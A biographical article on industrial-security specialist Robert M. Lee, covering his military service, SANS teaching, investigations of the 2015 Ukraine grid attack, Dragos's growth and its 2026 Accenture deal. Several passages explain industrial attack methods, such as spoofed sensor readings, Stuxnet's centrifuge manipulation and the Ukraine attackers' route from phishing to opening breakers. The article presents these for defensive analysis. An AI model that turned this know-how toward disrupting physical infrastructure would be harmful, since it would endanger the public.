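# Robert M. Lee: from US Air Force cyber officer to chief executive of Dragos

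## Air Force and National Security Agency service

Robert M. Lee is an American specialist in the security of industrial control systems, the computers that run power plants, pipelines, water works and factories. He is chief executive of Dragos, a company he co-founded in 2016 to protect such systems from hackers, and a lieutenant colonel in the Army National Guard. Governments and companies ask for his views because he has worked on the problem in several roles. Dragos's biography *Robert M. Lee* lists intelligence work for the US military, courses at the SANS Institute (a security training organisation) and a leading role in investigating the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. In July 2025 he testified to Congress for the fifth time, at a hearing that the House Committee on Homeland Security published as *Fully Operational* (2026). Some of his advice favours the kind of product his company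 sells.

### IT, OT and the control loop

Information technology (IT) means an organisation's business computers and networks, which carry its email, payroll and customer records. Operational technology (OT) means the computers, networks and devices that monitor and run physical processes. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that directly controls an industrial process, though Lee often uses "OT" and "ICS" together. On the podcast Cyber Focus, in *OT Under Threat* (2024), he described OT as everything in IT "plus physics".

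Suppose such a system keeps the water in a town's tank at three metres. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, a small, rugged computer that compares it with the target. If the level has dropped to 2.8 metres, the controller starts a pump and runs it until the level is back at three. Engineers call this repeated cycle of measuring, comparing and adjusting a control loop, and it may run for years. An operator follows the level on a screen and can change the target, and an engineer can rewrite the controller's program from a workstation.

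An attacker who reaches this loop can do damage without stealing anything. Raising the target to five metres makes the tank overflow, and so does freezing the level reading at 2.8 metres. With the frozen reading, the operator sees only a slightly low tank with the pump running, which looks normal. Both attacks fail if a mechanical float switch cuts the pump's power at 3.5 metres, whatever the software does. Lee drew the same distinction on another podcast, WE'RE IN!, in *Robert M. Lee on Hacking Industrial Systems, Pay Transparency and Oysters*. He argued that a flaw in a single controller may not matter much, and that a plan to kill people by opening a valve fails if the valve does not open far enough. The danger depends on whether an intruder can get from an engineer's workstation to the controller, and from there to a valve whose movement does harm. The intruder may not need a software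 flaw, since the equipment's normal functions can be enough.

Office security practices work poorly in such a place. Lee said on Cyber Focus that IT departments commonly replace equipment every two to five years, while industrial equipment often stays in use for 20 to 40. IT departments also install security updates as soon as they can. At the tank, an update that restarts the controller leaves the pump without instructions, so the engineers may have to wait for planned maintenance to install it.

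IT staff routinely take inventory of a network by sending queries to every device on it. On the podcast Hack the Plant, Lee said he knew of dozens of cases in which this scanning had tripped controllers or slowed industrial networks. He also claimed that scanning had caused more power outages than Russia, China and Iran combined. He offered no figures for the comparison, and he had a commercial interest in it because Dragos had built its product around passive listening while competitors sold scanning. His narrower warning that scanning can disrupt equipment is easier to accept, because a device that cannot handle an unexpected message may stop. Lee did not object to active queries during maintenance, with the plant's permission.

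Stuxnet was the first publicly known malicious code to damage machinery by these means. Its target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where Siemens controllers ran centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium isotopes. The journalist Kim Zetter, who wrote a book on the case, described two versions to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The first recorded normal readings for 30 days, then closed exit valves on some centrifuges for two hours or until the gas pressure reached five times its usual value. The second raised the centrifuges' speed from 1,064 to 1,400 hertz for 15 minutes, waited 13 days, then slowed them to 2 hertz for 50 minutes, which let the separated isotopes mix again.

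During the sabotage, both versions of Stuxnet played the recorded readings back on the engineers' screens, a more elaborate form of the frozen reading at the tank. If the engineers inspected a controller's program, Stuxnet hid its own code from them. Iran reportedly lost about 1,000 centrifuges. The attackers had to understand uranium gas and rotor materials as well as software, and Zetter said they built a makeshift set of centrifuges to rehearse on.

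### From the Academy to the NSA

Lee was interested in control systems before Stuxnet came to light in June 2010, the same month the Air Force opened the school where he trained as a cyber officer. Both his parents were enlisted members of the Air Force, and he joined through the US Air Force Academy. As a cadet he spent summers in Cameroon with the charity Engineers Without Borders, helping to build water filters and wind turbines. He told The CyberWire in *Robert Lee* (2020) that the turbines charged car batteries, which gave people light to work by in the evening. He also said in the interview that he thought protecting data was very important but had no interest in doing it.

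Lee graduated with a commission as a second lieutenant, turned down pilot training and became a cyber warfare operations officer. He seldom gives dates for these years, but other sources help narrow them. In *The Interim Years of Cyberspace*, an article for the *Air & Space Power Journal*, Lee (2013) wrote that the school at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi had opened on 21 June 2010 with a six-month course. He graduated from the school, so he cannot have finished before the end of that year. By early 2013 he was a first lieutenant commanding a flight, a subdivision of a squadron, at an intelligence squadron in Germany. He had left the service by about September 2015, since his blog lists his farewell post directly beneath his reply to an article of 9 September that year. Industrial Cyber's *Hall of Fame* interview dates the start of his career in OT security to 2009, which probably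 counts work he did as a cadet.

Lee took an irregular route to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence from communications and computer networks. In his farewell post, *Reflecting on the Leadership I Saw in the Air Force*, he recalled that the captain in charge of him at his first squadron disliked both cyber officers and Academy graduates. Lee began to publish papers and speak at conferences, which caught the attention of his group commander. The commander offered him a move deeper into the intelligence agencies, although Lee had not served his allotted time at the base and no formal post was waiting for him. Lee was fairly sure that the commander had broken many rules to arrange it.

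Lee told Cyber Focus that he was in Germany when the NSA put him in charge of a team and told him to find the "unknown unknowns", meaning state hackers the agency was not yet tracking. He said he asked what the agency was doing about control systems, found that his superiors did not know what those were, and made the systems his subject. He tells the story as comedy, and the dialogue has probably been polished in retelling. In his version, the superiors explain that Donald Rumsfeld, who made the phrase famous, is keen on the idea, but Rumsfeld had already left the Pentagon in 2006.

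Lee said on WE'RE IN! that the government had seen few attacks on industrial sites and believed they were rare, but it was gathering its data from office networks. He compared it to a drunk who looks for his keys under the street lamp because that is where the light is. Once the team began to collect data from industrial networks, he said, it found intrusions by the states it expected and by others it had not thought capable of them. According to Hart Energy's profile *Robert M. Lee*, he spent much of this time tracking threats to oil and gas sites.

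The NSA work is classified, and the public knows of it mainly from Lee's own account and from biographies that repeat it. *About*, the biography on his own site, describes "a first-of-its-kind mission" to identify threats to industrial infrastructure. Dragos, SANS and New America, in *Robert M. Lee*, use the same phrase or nearly the same, so they don't independently confirm it. While he was still in the Air Force, the magazine *SIGNAL* identified him in late 2013 as a flight commander and "national-level cyberteam lead", and the security conference TROOPERS, in *Rob Lee*, introduced him as the leader of a national-level cyber defence team. These descriptions give some support to his account of his seniority, but they don't show that the mission was the first of its kind at the NSA. In his interviews, Lee does not say how many intrusions there were or name any victims.

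His street lamp argument does not depend on the secret findings, though. A monitor on an office network cannot record a command that passes between two machines inside a plant. Much of what Lee later taught and sold under the name "OT visibility" rests on that point. OT visibility means knowing which devices are on an industrial network and recording what they do.

### Articles on Air Force cyber policy

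Lee published a good deal while serving. In *The Interim Years of Cyberspace* he compared the cyber weapons of the time with military aircraft between the world wars. He wrote that both could reach civilians far from any battlefield, so a government had to use them responsibly and first consider how its own citizens would feel about their use. To show what a control system failure can do, he cited the August 2009 accident at Russia's largest dam. By his account, a fire at a distant power station broke communications, a surge of water tore a 940-ton turbine apart, and 75 people died. No attacker was involved, but he thought a deliberate strike could do the same or worse.

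In that article, Lee argued that commanders should have more access to offensive operations, and he considered breaking into enemy networks and readying weapons there a proper part of preparing for a conflict. He also argued that the government classified too much, which kept useful warnings from the engineers who ran civilian infrastructure. Stuxnet shared a common code base with Duqu, a program for stealing information, and from this Lee inferred that attackers would build reusable platforms able to strike many military and civilian sectors. He called that threat "not merely possible but probable". PIPEDREAM, a toolkit that Dragos helped to analyse in 2022 before anyone had used it against its targets, fits the description well.

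A second article, *The Failing of Air Force Cyber*, published in *SIGNAL* in November 2013, got Lee into trouble. It attacked the Air Force's 2010 decision to relabel its communications staff as cyber staff. Lee wrote that setting up and maintaining networks was vital but different from hunting an intruder, and that installing a vendor's patches was maintenance, not defence. Only two of about 15 students in a class at the Keesler school went on to operational cyber missions, so the teaching had to suit the rest, and the two had to learn their trade afterwards. He proposed splitting the communications and cyber communities. Earlier that year he had praised the "high-quality education" at Keesler. In November he still praised the instructors, but now thought the Air Force had given them an impossible task.

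Fellow officers disagreed in the comments beneath the article. One wrote that planners had to build a force quickly, before US Cyber Command existed or anyone had stated what it would need, and that converting an existing career field was the only fast way. Another replied that the service was preparing these officers to lead, and that people who wanted to stay technical should have enlisted. Both objections have some merit, but neither answers Lee's complaint that a commander could not tell from a person's job code or badge whether that person could do the work. According to Lee, senior officers threatened him daily, some with formal punishment, while his own commanders took the calls and at least one general privately encouraged him.

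The Air Force later divided the career field into network operations (17D) and cyber warfare operations (17S). In *Disruptive by Design*, a *SIGNAL* column he wrote as a captain, Lee called the change "mostly an insulting hand wave". The two job descriptions overlapped, and most of the training was still the same. He wrote that operators were teaching themselves in their own time and that the service was losing them through mismanagement.

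### Leaving as a captain

In the farewell post, Lee said he would keep his reasons for leaving to himself. He gave some of them a decade later, when he announced that he was joining the Army National Guard. In *Back in Military Service*, Lee (2025) wrote that the Air Force had ordered him out of the NSA and back into the wider service, which he found highly political and, on cyber matters, dysfunctional. He said it treated his enlisted troops as interchangeable. A specialist who wrote exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws, might be reassigned to patching servers without being asked, because both jobs counted as "cyber". People were leaving, and he saw no way to help from inside. He also cited disagreements about offensive operations and their consequences for civilian infrastructure around the world.

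His complaint about personnel is the better supported of the two reasons, since it appears in everything he wrote on the subject from late 2013 onward. He mentioned the disagreement over offence in part of one sentence, ten years after the event, and did not say which operations or policies he had in mind. As a captain he had complained in print of nearly the opposite problem, that it was harder to get permission to disable a router than to kill someone. The two views are compatible. He may have wanted quicker approval for narrow military actions and more restraint around civilian power and water, as his 2013 warning about civilians suggests. He also had first-hand experience of offensive work. The Cipher Brief, in *Robert M. Lee*, credits him with attack missions as well as defence and intelligence, and on Cyber Focus he recalled a time on "the offensive side of the house", when operators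 had to craft each industrial attack by hand for a single site.

Michael Assante, who worked on industrial security at SANS, had encouraged Lee to write a course on monitoring control systems and responding to attacks on them. Lee told Industrial Cyber that this began his move out of the military.

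## Teaching industrial security and investigating the 2015 Ukraine blackout

### The SANS courses

The course that Assante encouraged Lee to write was ICS515, now titled *ICS Visibility, Detection, and Response*. It teaches students to identify the devices on an industrial network, find an intruder in its recorded traffic and respond without endangering the process. Lee's SANS faculty page also lists him as lead author of FOR578, *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, and co-author of the introductory course ICS310, *ICS Cybersecurity Foundations*. Cyber threat intelligence is the analysis of who is attacking, how and why, written to help a defender make a decision. FOR578 teaches students to gather, judge and report the evidence.

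Lee wrote ICS515 before he co-founded Dragos in 2016. His slides for the webcast *Analyzing the DHS/FBI's GRIZZLY STEPPE Report*, about a December 2016 US government report on Russian hacking, list ICS515 and FOR578 but not ICS310, which came later. GIAC, the certification body linked to SANS, offers the GRID certificate for ICS515 and the GCTI certificate for FOR578.

In April 2020, SANS and Dragos organised a free online contest in industrial security. Lee said beforehand that beginners would answer multiple-choice questions about industrial protocols, while more experienced players would read a controller's program. The hardest tasks required players to identify devices and spot attacks in recordings of network traffic. All the tasks were defensive. More than 3,500 people had already signed up for the accompanying conference.

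### Two disputed attacks

Lee also wrote case studies of reported attacks with Assante and Tim Conway, another SANS instructor. Some, including *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack* (2014), relied entirely on public accounts. The three looked for lessons even in stories they doubted, including the subject of their first case study.

On 5 August 2008 the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan oil pipeline exploded near Refahiye in Turkey. In December 2014 Bloomberg, citing four anonymous sources, reported that hackers had caused the blast and suggested Russia was responsible. By its account, the hackers got in through surveillance cameras, silenced the alarms and raised the pressure until the pipe burst. In the same story, which the Daily Herald republished as *Mysterious '08 pipeline blast in Turkey opened new cyberwar era*, the pipeline's Turkish operator denied that anyone had tampered with its computers.

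Six months later the German journalist Hakan Tanriverdi reported on an internal audit that contradicted Bloomberg. As Lee summarised it, the cameras were installed only after the explosion, the valve stations had no wireless link to tamper with, and there were explosives at the site. The explosives fitted an earlier theory that Kurdish militants had attacked the pipeline. Lee was cautious about the audit's statement that the new cameras ran on separate lines, warning that supposedly separate networks often turn out to be connected. His main objection to Bloomberg's story was that nobody had produced real evidence for it.

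The title of his post, "Closing the Case", was a little too strong. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) still listed equipment failure, terrorism and a cyberattack as rival explanations, and noted that a maintenance team had repaired faulty welds six weeks before the blast. But the laboratory offered no new evidence of hacking and presented its own version of the attack as a training scenario. Lee was right that the story lacked support. He also thought the case showed that industrial sites seldom kept the records needed for root cause analysis, which means working out whether an attack, a malfunction or an operator's error caused an incident.

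The second dispute was with Norse, a Californian security company that ran millions of decoy systems on the internet and recorded whoever contacted them. In January 2015 Norse sent US officials a bulletin on Iran, in which it claimed there had been more than 500,000 attacks on industrial control systems in 24 months. Lee, still an Air Force officer, saw it in February. He told The Daily Beast (*The Overhyping of Iran's Cyberarmy*, 2015) that he had warned Norse not to publish the claims because they were "absolutely not true".

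In April, Norse and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, were about to release a longer report. Lee criticized it in *Security firm's Iran report mostly hype*, an opinion piece for The Christian Science Monitor. He explained that the "attacks" were scans, automated messages that check which computers answer. The scans came from Iranian addresses, including some at universities and hospitals, and had reached Norse's decoys, not real plants. An Iranian address does not show who was using the computer, let alone that the government was. Lee, Assante and Conway added in a critique for SANS that no accepted definition of an attack includes a scan. VICE covered their critique in *Did Iran Launch a Cyberattack Against the US?*

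Lee had based his article on an earlier text, and the final report left out the figure of 500,000. The report's defenders replied in *FAQ Iranian cyberthreat and AEI/Norse* (2015) that they had found systematic, stealthy probing. They also denied claiming that their data showed Iranian attacks on industrial control systems, although their report had described activity that "targets industrial control systems" and might be preparation for damaging them. Norse's lawyer sent SANS a five-page letter, and SANS then took down its critique to correct statements that Norse disputed.

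Norse never substantiated the figure, and one of its senior vice presidents told The Daily Beast that the company had probably dropped whatever it could not corroborate. In January 2016 Norse fired its chief executive and nearly collapsed. Krebs (2016), in *Sources*, quoted Norse's former chief data scientist, who compared the data to ordinary web server logs. A former employee commented on the article that he had arranged for Lee to brief the executives, but that they then refused to let him review the longer report.

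Lee also wrote in the opinion piece that Iran was very likely improving its ability to attack infrastructure. The think tank CSIS, in *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, lists later incidents at American water systems that it connects with Iran, including some in 2023 and 2026. These incidents support Lee's view of Iran, but they do not show that the scans Norse reported were attacks.

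### The attack on Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015 parts of Ukraine lost power, and Ukrainian officials soon blamed Russian hackers. Lee and his SANS colleagues were sceptical at first because industrial companies often have reliability problems, and some wrongly blame them on malware that happens to be on the network. The team started work on 25 December and changed its mind as malware samples and operators' accounts came in. It announced its conclusion in early January in Assante's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

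In March 2016, Lee, Assante and Conway published a full account, *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, with SANS and E-ISAC, a body through which North American electricity companies share security warnings. The analysis traces the attack back more than six months, to emails sent to office staff at three regional electricity distributors. Attached Word and Excel files displayed a prompt to enable macros, small programs inside a document, which then installed a remote-access tool called BlackEnergy 3. The attackers stole passwords and used them to enter the industrial networks through the companies' remote connections. They learned to operate the control software, which differed at each company, and wrote damaging code for the devices that pass commands to substations.

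At about 3:35 p.m. the attackers took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and began opening circuit breakers. They struck all three companies within 30 minutes. They also wiped computers and ruined the devices that relayed commands, so nobody could close the breakers remotely. At one or more companies, they shut off backup power and flooded the call centre with thousands of calls.

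About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. The distributors restored it by having staff operate the equipment by hand, and two months later they were still running with reduced computer control. The analysis rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and reached a small share of customers. Its public count of at least 27 substations is probably too low, as the authors suspected, since the same document lists 30 at one company alone.

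Some early reports had blamed the blackout on BlackEnergy 3 or on KillDisk, the program that wiped the computers. Lee and his co-authors showed that neither could have caused it. The attackers opened the breakers with the distributors' own control software, much as an intruder at the water tank could change the target level. Lee and his co-authors used the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, a model that Lee and Assante had published in 2015, which divides an industrial attack into two stages. Attackers first break in and gather information, then develop, test and use a way to disrupt the process. The second stage takes time, which gives defenders longer to notice the attackers.

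Lee's claim to a leading role in the investigation holds for this public analysis, but the official inquiry was separate. A US government team took part in that inquiry with the Ukrainians. It relied largely on interviews and could not independently review the technical evidence, some of which members of the SANS team had seen through private channels. The SANS team rated the attack five out of five, meaning confirmed, and the available technical detail four out of five. The team had no recordings of network traffic from the attack or logs from the substation devices, so OT visibility was lacking even in this unusually well-documented case.

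### Grading an intelligence judgement

In *Structuring Cyber Threat Intelligence Assessments*, a post for beginners, Lee (2022) explained how he grades conclusions, starting with the difference between facts and assessments. Whether malware is on a company's computer is a question of fact, because someone can check. An assessment is a judgement that goes a step beyond the evidence, such as whether the attackers chose that company or hit it by chance. Only assessments should carry one of Lee's three confidence levels, which indicate how well the analyst thinks the evidence supports them.

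| Confidence | Supporting information | Sources | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Some | Probably one | Known gaps remain |
| Moderate | Several pieces | Possibly still one | Analyst has allowed for the gaps, though some remain |
| High | Most of what is available | Almost always several | All but certain not to change the conclusion |

Lee uses "source" to mean a place that information comes from. A judgement based only on ten malware samples from one public repository is therefore single-sourced, even though each sample is a separate piece of information. A collection gap is useful information that the analyst does not have. At a power plant, for example, an analyst might have the malware but not know how it arrived or who had been logging in to the server that controlled it.

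Lee likes to write an assessment in a fixed order: confidence, analysis, evidence, sources. His example concerns ELECTRUM, a threat group, meaning a set of intrusions that analysts attribute to one actor and track under one name. He assesses with moderate confidence that ELECTRUM is targeting Ukraine's electricity sector. His evidence is intrusions at a transmission substation in Kyiv, and his sources are his company's incident response team and data published by Ukraine's security service.

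The intrusions at the substation are facts, but the claim that they belong to a campaign against the whole sector is an assessment, and one substation is weak evidence for it. A second source adds support, so "moderate" confidence is reasonable. Signs of the same group at other Ukrainian electricity companies might justify "high" confidence.

By these rules, one confidence grade in the 2016 Ukraine analysis looks too high. Lee and his co-authors assessed "with high confidence" that the attackers had tested their methods beforehand, because success by luck would not fit such a professional operation. They could not observe the testing, which would have happened on the attackers' own equipment, so they inferred it from the attack itself. Their conclusion is plausible, but "moderate" would fit Lee's later definition better. They were more careful about attribution and did not address who was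 responsible. Lee wrote in 2022 that companies too often claim high confidence about who was responsible when they have only malware or data from one incident.

Lee's rule of thumb is that 40 to 60% of a team's assessments should be low confidence, 20 to 30% moderate and 10 to 20% high. Raising the confidence level takes time and more sources, and a customer who can already act on a low-confidence assessment should not have to wait. Lee concedes that a low-confidence assessment may not be enough to support a decision by itself. The percentages come from his experience, not from a count of published assessments.

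Lee advises analysts to tie phrases such as "even chance" to numbers, as the CIA analyst Sherman Kent did, but he gives no probabilities for his three confidence levels. They grade the evidence, not the likelihood of the conclusion. A customer therefore cannot check whether a team's moderate-confidence assessments prove right as often as they should.

### Planning from real attacks

In a 2021 essay for the World Economic Forum, Lee argued that companies should plan their defences as safety engineers do. Engineers who study a plant's hazards work through scenarios in which several things go wrong and lead to an accident, rather than looking at each valve or alarm alone. They then look for places to interrupt the sequence. Lee thought security staff spent too much effort on single items such as malware and patches.

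He illustrated this with a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. In 2017 a group that Dragos calls XENOTIME attacked the plant's safety systems, which, like the float switch at the tank, shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous. The group had been inside the company since 2014 and had taken more than a dozen steps before it used its malware, TRISIS. Defenders shared technical details of the malware, but the attackers could easily change those details. Lee observed that the group repeated many of its other steps elsewhere, so a company that watches for them has several chances to catch it.

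Lee recommended building some scenarios from documented attacks and others from the worst outcomes for a plant. For the second kind, engineers and security staff would choose those outcomes and ask how an intruder might cause them. Starting from outcomes partly answers the objection that past attacks are few and the next one may be different.

A safety engineer can estimate that a part will fail once in 10 or 100 years, but Lee thought such estimates were useless against people who choose when to attack. In his view, a company should simply decide whether it wants to be ready for a scenario. That avoids false precision, but a company that cannot afford to prepare for every scenario still has to rank them, which is hard without some idea of which are more likely.

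### The Five Critical Controls

Lee and Conway applied similar reasoning in a 2022 SANS paper, *The Five ICS Cybersecurity Critical Controls*. According to SANS Institute's *Defense is Doable*, Lee told Congress in July 2025 that SANS had analysed "every industrial cyberattack that's ever taken place" and found five controls that worked. He cannot have meant this literally, since he had written in 2015 that some incidents go unreported. In the quoted passage he credited SANS with the work, though he was an author of the paper himself, and his company sells products for the third control. The Ukraine attack, which he had studied before Dragos had such a business, does support most of the list:

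1. An incident response plan written for the industrial process, so that staff know how to keep it running safely during an attack. In Ukraine, the ability to work by hand brought the power back.
2. A defensible architecture, which means dividing networks and limiting the paths between them. The Ukrainian attackers moved from office computers to the industrial network.
3. Monitoring of the industrial network. The distributors appear to have had none, and the attackers went unnoticed for months.
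4. Secure remote access, with a second proof of identity besides a password. The distributors' remote connections seem to have accepted a password alone.
5. Risk-based vulnerability management, which means fixing first the software flaws that could give an attacker access to the process or control over it. This would have helped least in Ukraine, where investigators found no sign that the attackers had exploited a software flaw.

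## Building Dragos and advising governments, 2016 to 2026

Lee started Dragos in 2016 with Jon Lavender and Justin Cavinee, who had worked with him at the NSA on finding intruders in industrial networks. In a December 2020 post about the company's early years, Lee wrote that all three had "abhorred" the idea of becoming a software vendor. They went ahead because existing products mostly applied office security practices to industrial plants. He was already training people through ICS515, but he thought they also needed tools made for industrial networks.

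The company sells monitoring software, threat intelligence and the services of specialists (Dragos, 2026). The software identifies the devices on a network and looks for signs of an attack. Analysts track threat groups and report on them, and Dragos uses their findings in the software. Customers can also hire Dragos staff to test their defences or respond to an intrusion. Electricity, water and gas companies in the US and Canada with less than $100 million in revenue get the software and training free. By Lee's count, that covers nearly 98% of the utilities in the two countries.

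### Three objections from investors

Lee pitched to well over 100 investors for his first large funding round, and most turned him down. Many told him that earlier companies had failed to sell industrial security because plants spent money on it only out of fear or to satisfy a regulator. Lee replied that the failed products were IT tools with new marketing, and that engineers would pay for something that worked. Demand has grown more slowly than Lee implied. In 2025 he guessed that only about 10% of American infrastructure had any OT monitoring, and he praised a new federal rule that requires larger electric utilities to install it.

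Investors also thought the market was too small, and some offered money only if Lee planned to sell the company quickly. He answered that they were thinking of power and oil companies and forgetting factories, mines, railways, airports and the cooling systems in data centres. He cited estimates that the market was worth $20 billion to $30 billion, though he doubted anyone could measure it accurately.

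The remaining objection was that IT and OT were merging, so ordinary security companies would soon cover both. Lee said they had merged long ago, since plants had been running Windows for more than a decade. He thought a plant still needed its own kind of security because an attack there had different consequences, whatever operating system the computers ran. Some investors also wanted him to drop the specialists, whose work earns lower margins than software. He refused because even large companies were new to the subject and needed advice as well as a product.

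| Round | Amount | Investors Lee named |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Not stated | DataTribe |
| Series A | $10 million | Energy Impact Partners, AllegisCyber |
| Series B | $37 million | Canaan, National Grid, Emerson, Schweitzer Engineering Labs |
| Series C (December 2020) | $110 million | National Grid and Koch Industries (leading), Saudi Aramco, HPE |

Much of this money came from companies that run or make industrial equipment. Lee gave most of the credit for the first $10 million to Energy Impact Partners, which electricity companies had set up. The electricity companies' support was better evidence of demand than his pitch, because they knew the problem from their own plants. By December 2020 Dragos had raised more than $158 million, and Lee wrote in March 2025 that its valuation had passed $1 billion "a few years ago". It then had nearly 500 employees.

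### The sale to Accenture

In the 2020 post, Lee said the founders had wanted a company that "would refuse to get acquired". In June 2026 he agreed to sell a majority stake to the consulting firm Accenture. Alspach (2026) reported in *Accenture Aims For OT Security Push With Dragos Deal* that Dragos and two smaller companies, runZero and NetRise, would together be worth $4.175 billion. Accenture expected the three to have about $208 million in annual recurring revenue that month, up 53% in a year, so the valuation was roughly 20 times that revenue. Dragos had bought the company Phosphorus earlier in June.

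Dragos completed its purchases of runZero and NetRise in September, after Accenture's investment had closed. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture strikes US$4.18 billion cybersecurity deal, shares fall on forecast cut* (2026) describes runZero as an asset intelligence company and NetRise as a device security specialist. gHale's *Dragos Deals for NetRise, runZero* (2026) reported that Lee had become chairman of the board as well as chief executive.

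Lee said Dragos would stay a "standalone and independent company" and would work with Accenture's competitors. He kept his job and Dragos kept its name, but a majority owner can usually replace a chief executive or change such a policy. The investors who expected him to sell were right, although it took ten years and, judging by the price, they seem to have underestimated the market. Accenture, which as the buyer had a reason to think the market large, put it at $27 billion for 2026. The three companies' revenue is less than 1% of that figure.

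With the purchases, Dragos also partly accepted the view of the investors who expected IT and OT to merge. It now describes its field as "extended" OT, or xOT, which includes connected devices, cloud services and related IT. It advertised an October webinar, *NetRise and runZero Join the Mission*, on how it was evolving to serve "federal and IT customers alongside the core OT mission". Lee can still argue that plants need separate treatment, but Dragos no longer sells only to plant operators.

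That autumn, Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026) also launched a foundation to help American utilities that cannot afford good defences, and Dragos (2026) hired Rob T. Lee, a SANS veteran (not to be confused with Robert M. Lee), as its first Chief AI Officer.

### TRISIS and PIPEDREAM

Two pieces of malware became central to Lee's warnings in these years. One was TRISIS, which XENOTIME used in 2017 against the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Lee called this the first cyberattack aimed directly at human life. The equivalent at the water tank would be to disable the float switch. That has no effect on an ordinary day, but if the attacker also raises the target level, no device stops the pump and the tank overflows.

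Kim Zetter, who calls the malware Triton, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers presumably planned such a combination, for example a chemical spill while the safety system was disabled. No second attack came. A flaw in their code made the safety system shut the plant down, which alerted the engineers. The attackers clearly accepted a risk of killing people, but any claim that they meant to is an inference. Lee presented his statement about human life as a fact, but under the rules for intelligence judgements he published the following year, it was an assessment and needed a confidence level.

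PIPEDREAM worried Lee for a different reason. In *Homogeneous Infrastructure and Scalable Attacks* (2019), he observed that industry had benefited from the differences between its sites. Two substations belonging to the same electricity company might have equipment from different makers, configured and connected in different ways, so an attacker who had learned to disrupt one would have to redo much of the work for the other. But if a hundred towns buy the same controller for their water tanks and set it up the same way, an attack developed for one tank may work on all of them.

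Dragos identified the PIPEDREAM malware in 2022 together with the NSA and a third party that Lee has not named. Stuxnet could damage only one kind of target, but Lee testified that PIPEDREAM could be used against equipment as varied as water pumps, gas turbine controls and the motors in drones. According to Zetter, who relied on Dragos's researchers, PIPEDREAM's makers seemed most interested in electricity and in oil and gas, especially liquefied natural gas. The malware could disable controllers permanently or undermine safety systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and E-ISAC helped warn operators before anyone had used it on its targets.

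The toolkit supports the 2019 essay because it shows that someone thought a general tool was worth building. It is less certain how well the toolkit would have worked at many sites, because nobody has seen it in use. An attacker can send the same command to every plant that uses the same controller, but he still has to find out which valve or breaker does harm at each one.

### The case against government defenders

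In 2020 the Secretary of Energy appointed Lee to the Electricity Advisory Committee, an unpaid group of experts that makes recommendations to the Department of Energy. That November he became vice-chair of its new subcommittee on grid resilience for national security, under Paul Stockton, a former assistant secretary of defence. The subcommittee's subjects included the electricity systems that military sites depend on. Lee has also attended the World Economic Forum's conference at Davos, and the Forum published his 2021 essay on safety engineering.

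Lee took the energy role while arguing that governments should do less to defend private companies' networks. In August 2020 he published a long post that split the issue into two questions, the first being whether governments could do this work. He thought they plainly could not. Audits kept finding weaknesses in the US government's own systems, and hackers had stolen data from its personnel office. He wrote that private analysts had overtaken government ones, and that he had seen his own threat reports copied in full, stamped as classified and passed back to industry without credit.

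Lee accepted that whether the government should rescue companies if it could was open to debate, but his answer was still no. He argued that companies stop preparing when they expect the government to rescue them. He had visited sites whose whole incident response plan was to call the Department of Homeland Security, which often intended only to give advice. Agencies also competed to offer help, and chief executives liked to hear from an official that all was well. Free government services could also destroy the private companies the government relied on.

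Lee made exceptions for federal work on election security, where there had been no market, and for competitive grants that paid companies to develop new tools, both of which he praised. He accepted that many companies could not afford security and that a government needed to know when a foreign state had broken into a power plant, but he offered no detailed plan for either problem.

Lee's company stood to lose from the policy he opposed. Part of that policy was CyberSentry, a programme in which CISA puts its own sensors on the networks of companies that volunteer. Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which analysed the data, gave the House committee some evidence in the programme's favour in 2025. In 2022 the laboratory's analysts had noticed a Chinese-made security camera on an industrial network sending out suspicious signals. They found such cameras at most of the participating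 companies, and CISA published instructions for finding them. But Gleason also said that the laboratory's funding agreement had lapsed the Sunday before the hearing. The sensors were still collecting data, but the analysts could not legally look at it, which would have given a company that relied on the sensors good reason to agree with Lee.

### The Bloomberg dispute

In June 2022 Bloomberg published an article about advice Lee had given the White House. The government had issued a 100-day plan for protecting industrial systems, and by Lee's account the article alleged that he had used meetings with officials to promote technical requirements that favoured Dragos. These included "high-fidelity sensor-based continuous network cybersecurity monitoring" and making shared data anonymous. Both matched Neighborhood Keeper, a Dragos system through which companies anonymously pool their monitoring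 findings. Lee said the story came from competitors' complaints.

He denied the allegation in a post on 10 June. He wrote that his advice in the meetings was general: use existing industry groups and speak to companies with one voice. He had offered to help write a plan and suggested leaving his name off it, since his involvement would distract from the recommendations. The White House consulted its ethics staff and declined the offer. Lee said he did not see the 100-day plan until the government published it.

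Lee said the disputed wording came from a white paper that an independent contractor had written and sent to dozens of experts for comment. An early draft had included requirements specific to Neighborhood Keeper. Lee said he replaced them with general language, taken from the Department of Energy and a congressional commission, that every competitor could satisfy. Dragos had developed Neighborhood Keeper under a competitive grant from the same department, so it matched that language. According to Lee, Bloomberg later added a clarification that he had not provided requirements to the White House.

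If so, it settles only the narrowest point, because Lee himself described a less direct route in which he edited a paper, the government read it, and some of its contents went into the plan. His edits may well have made the paper fairer to his competitors, but they left in a requirement for the kind of monitoring that Dragos sells. He believed in such monitoring before he had a company, so his advice may have been sincere as well as profitable. The offer to contribute without his name is harder to defend, because readers of a government plan would want to know that a vendor had helped write it.

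### Return to uniform

Lee joined the Army National Guard in February 2025 as a lieutenant colonel, two ranks above his old one. The Army told him that nobody had entered its cyber branch directly at that rank before. The minimum commitment is about 49 days a year, which let him keep running Dragos. He serves in Virginia with the 91st Cyber Brigade, where his first post was executive officer of the battalion that runs the Cyber Fortress exercise. His task is to write a national plan for responding to attacks on OT.

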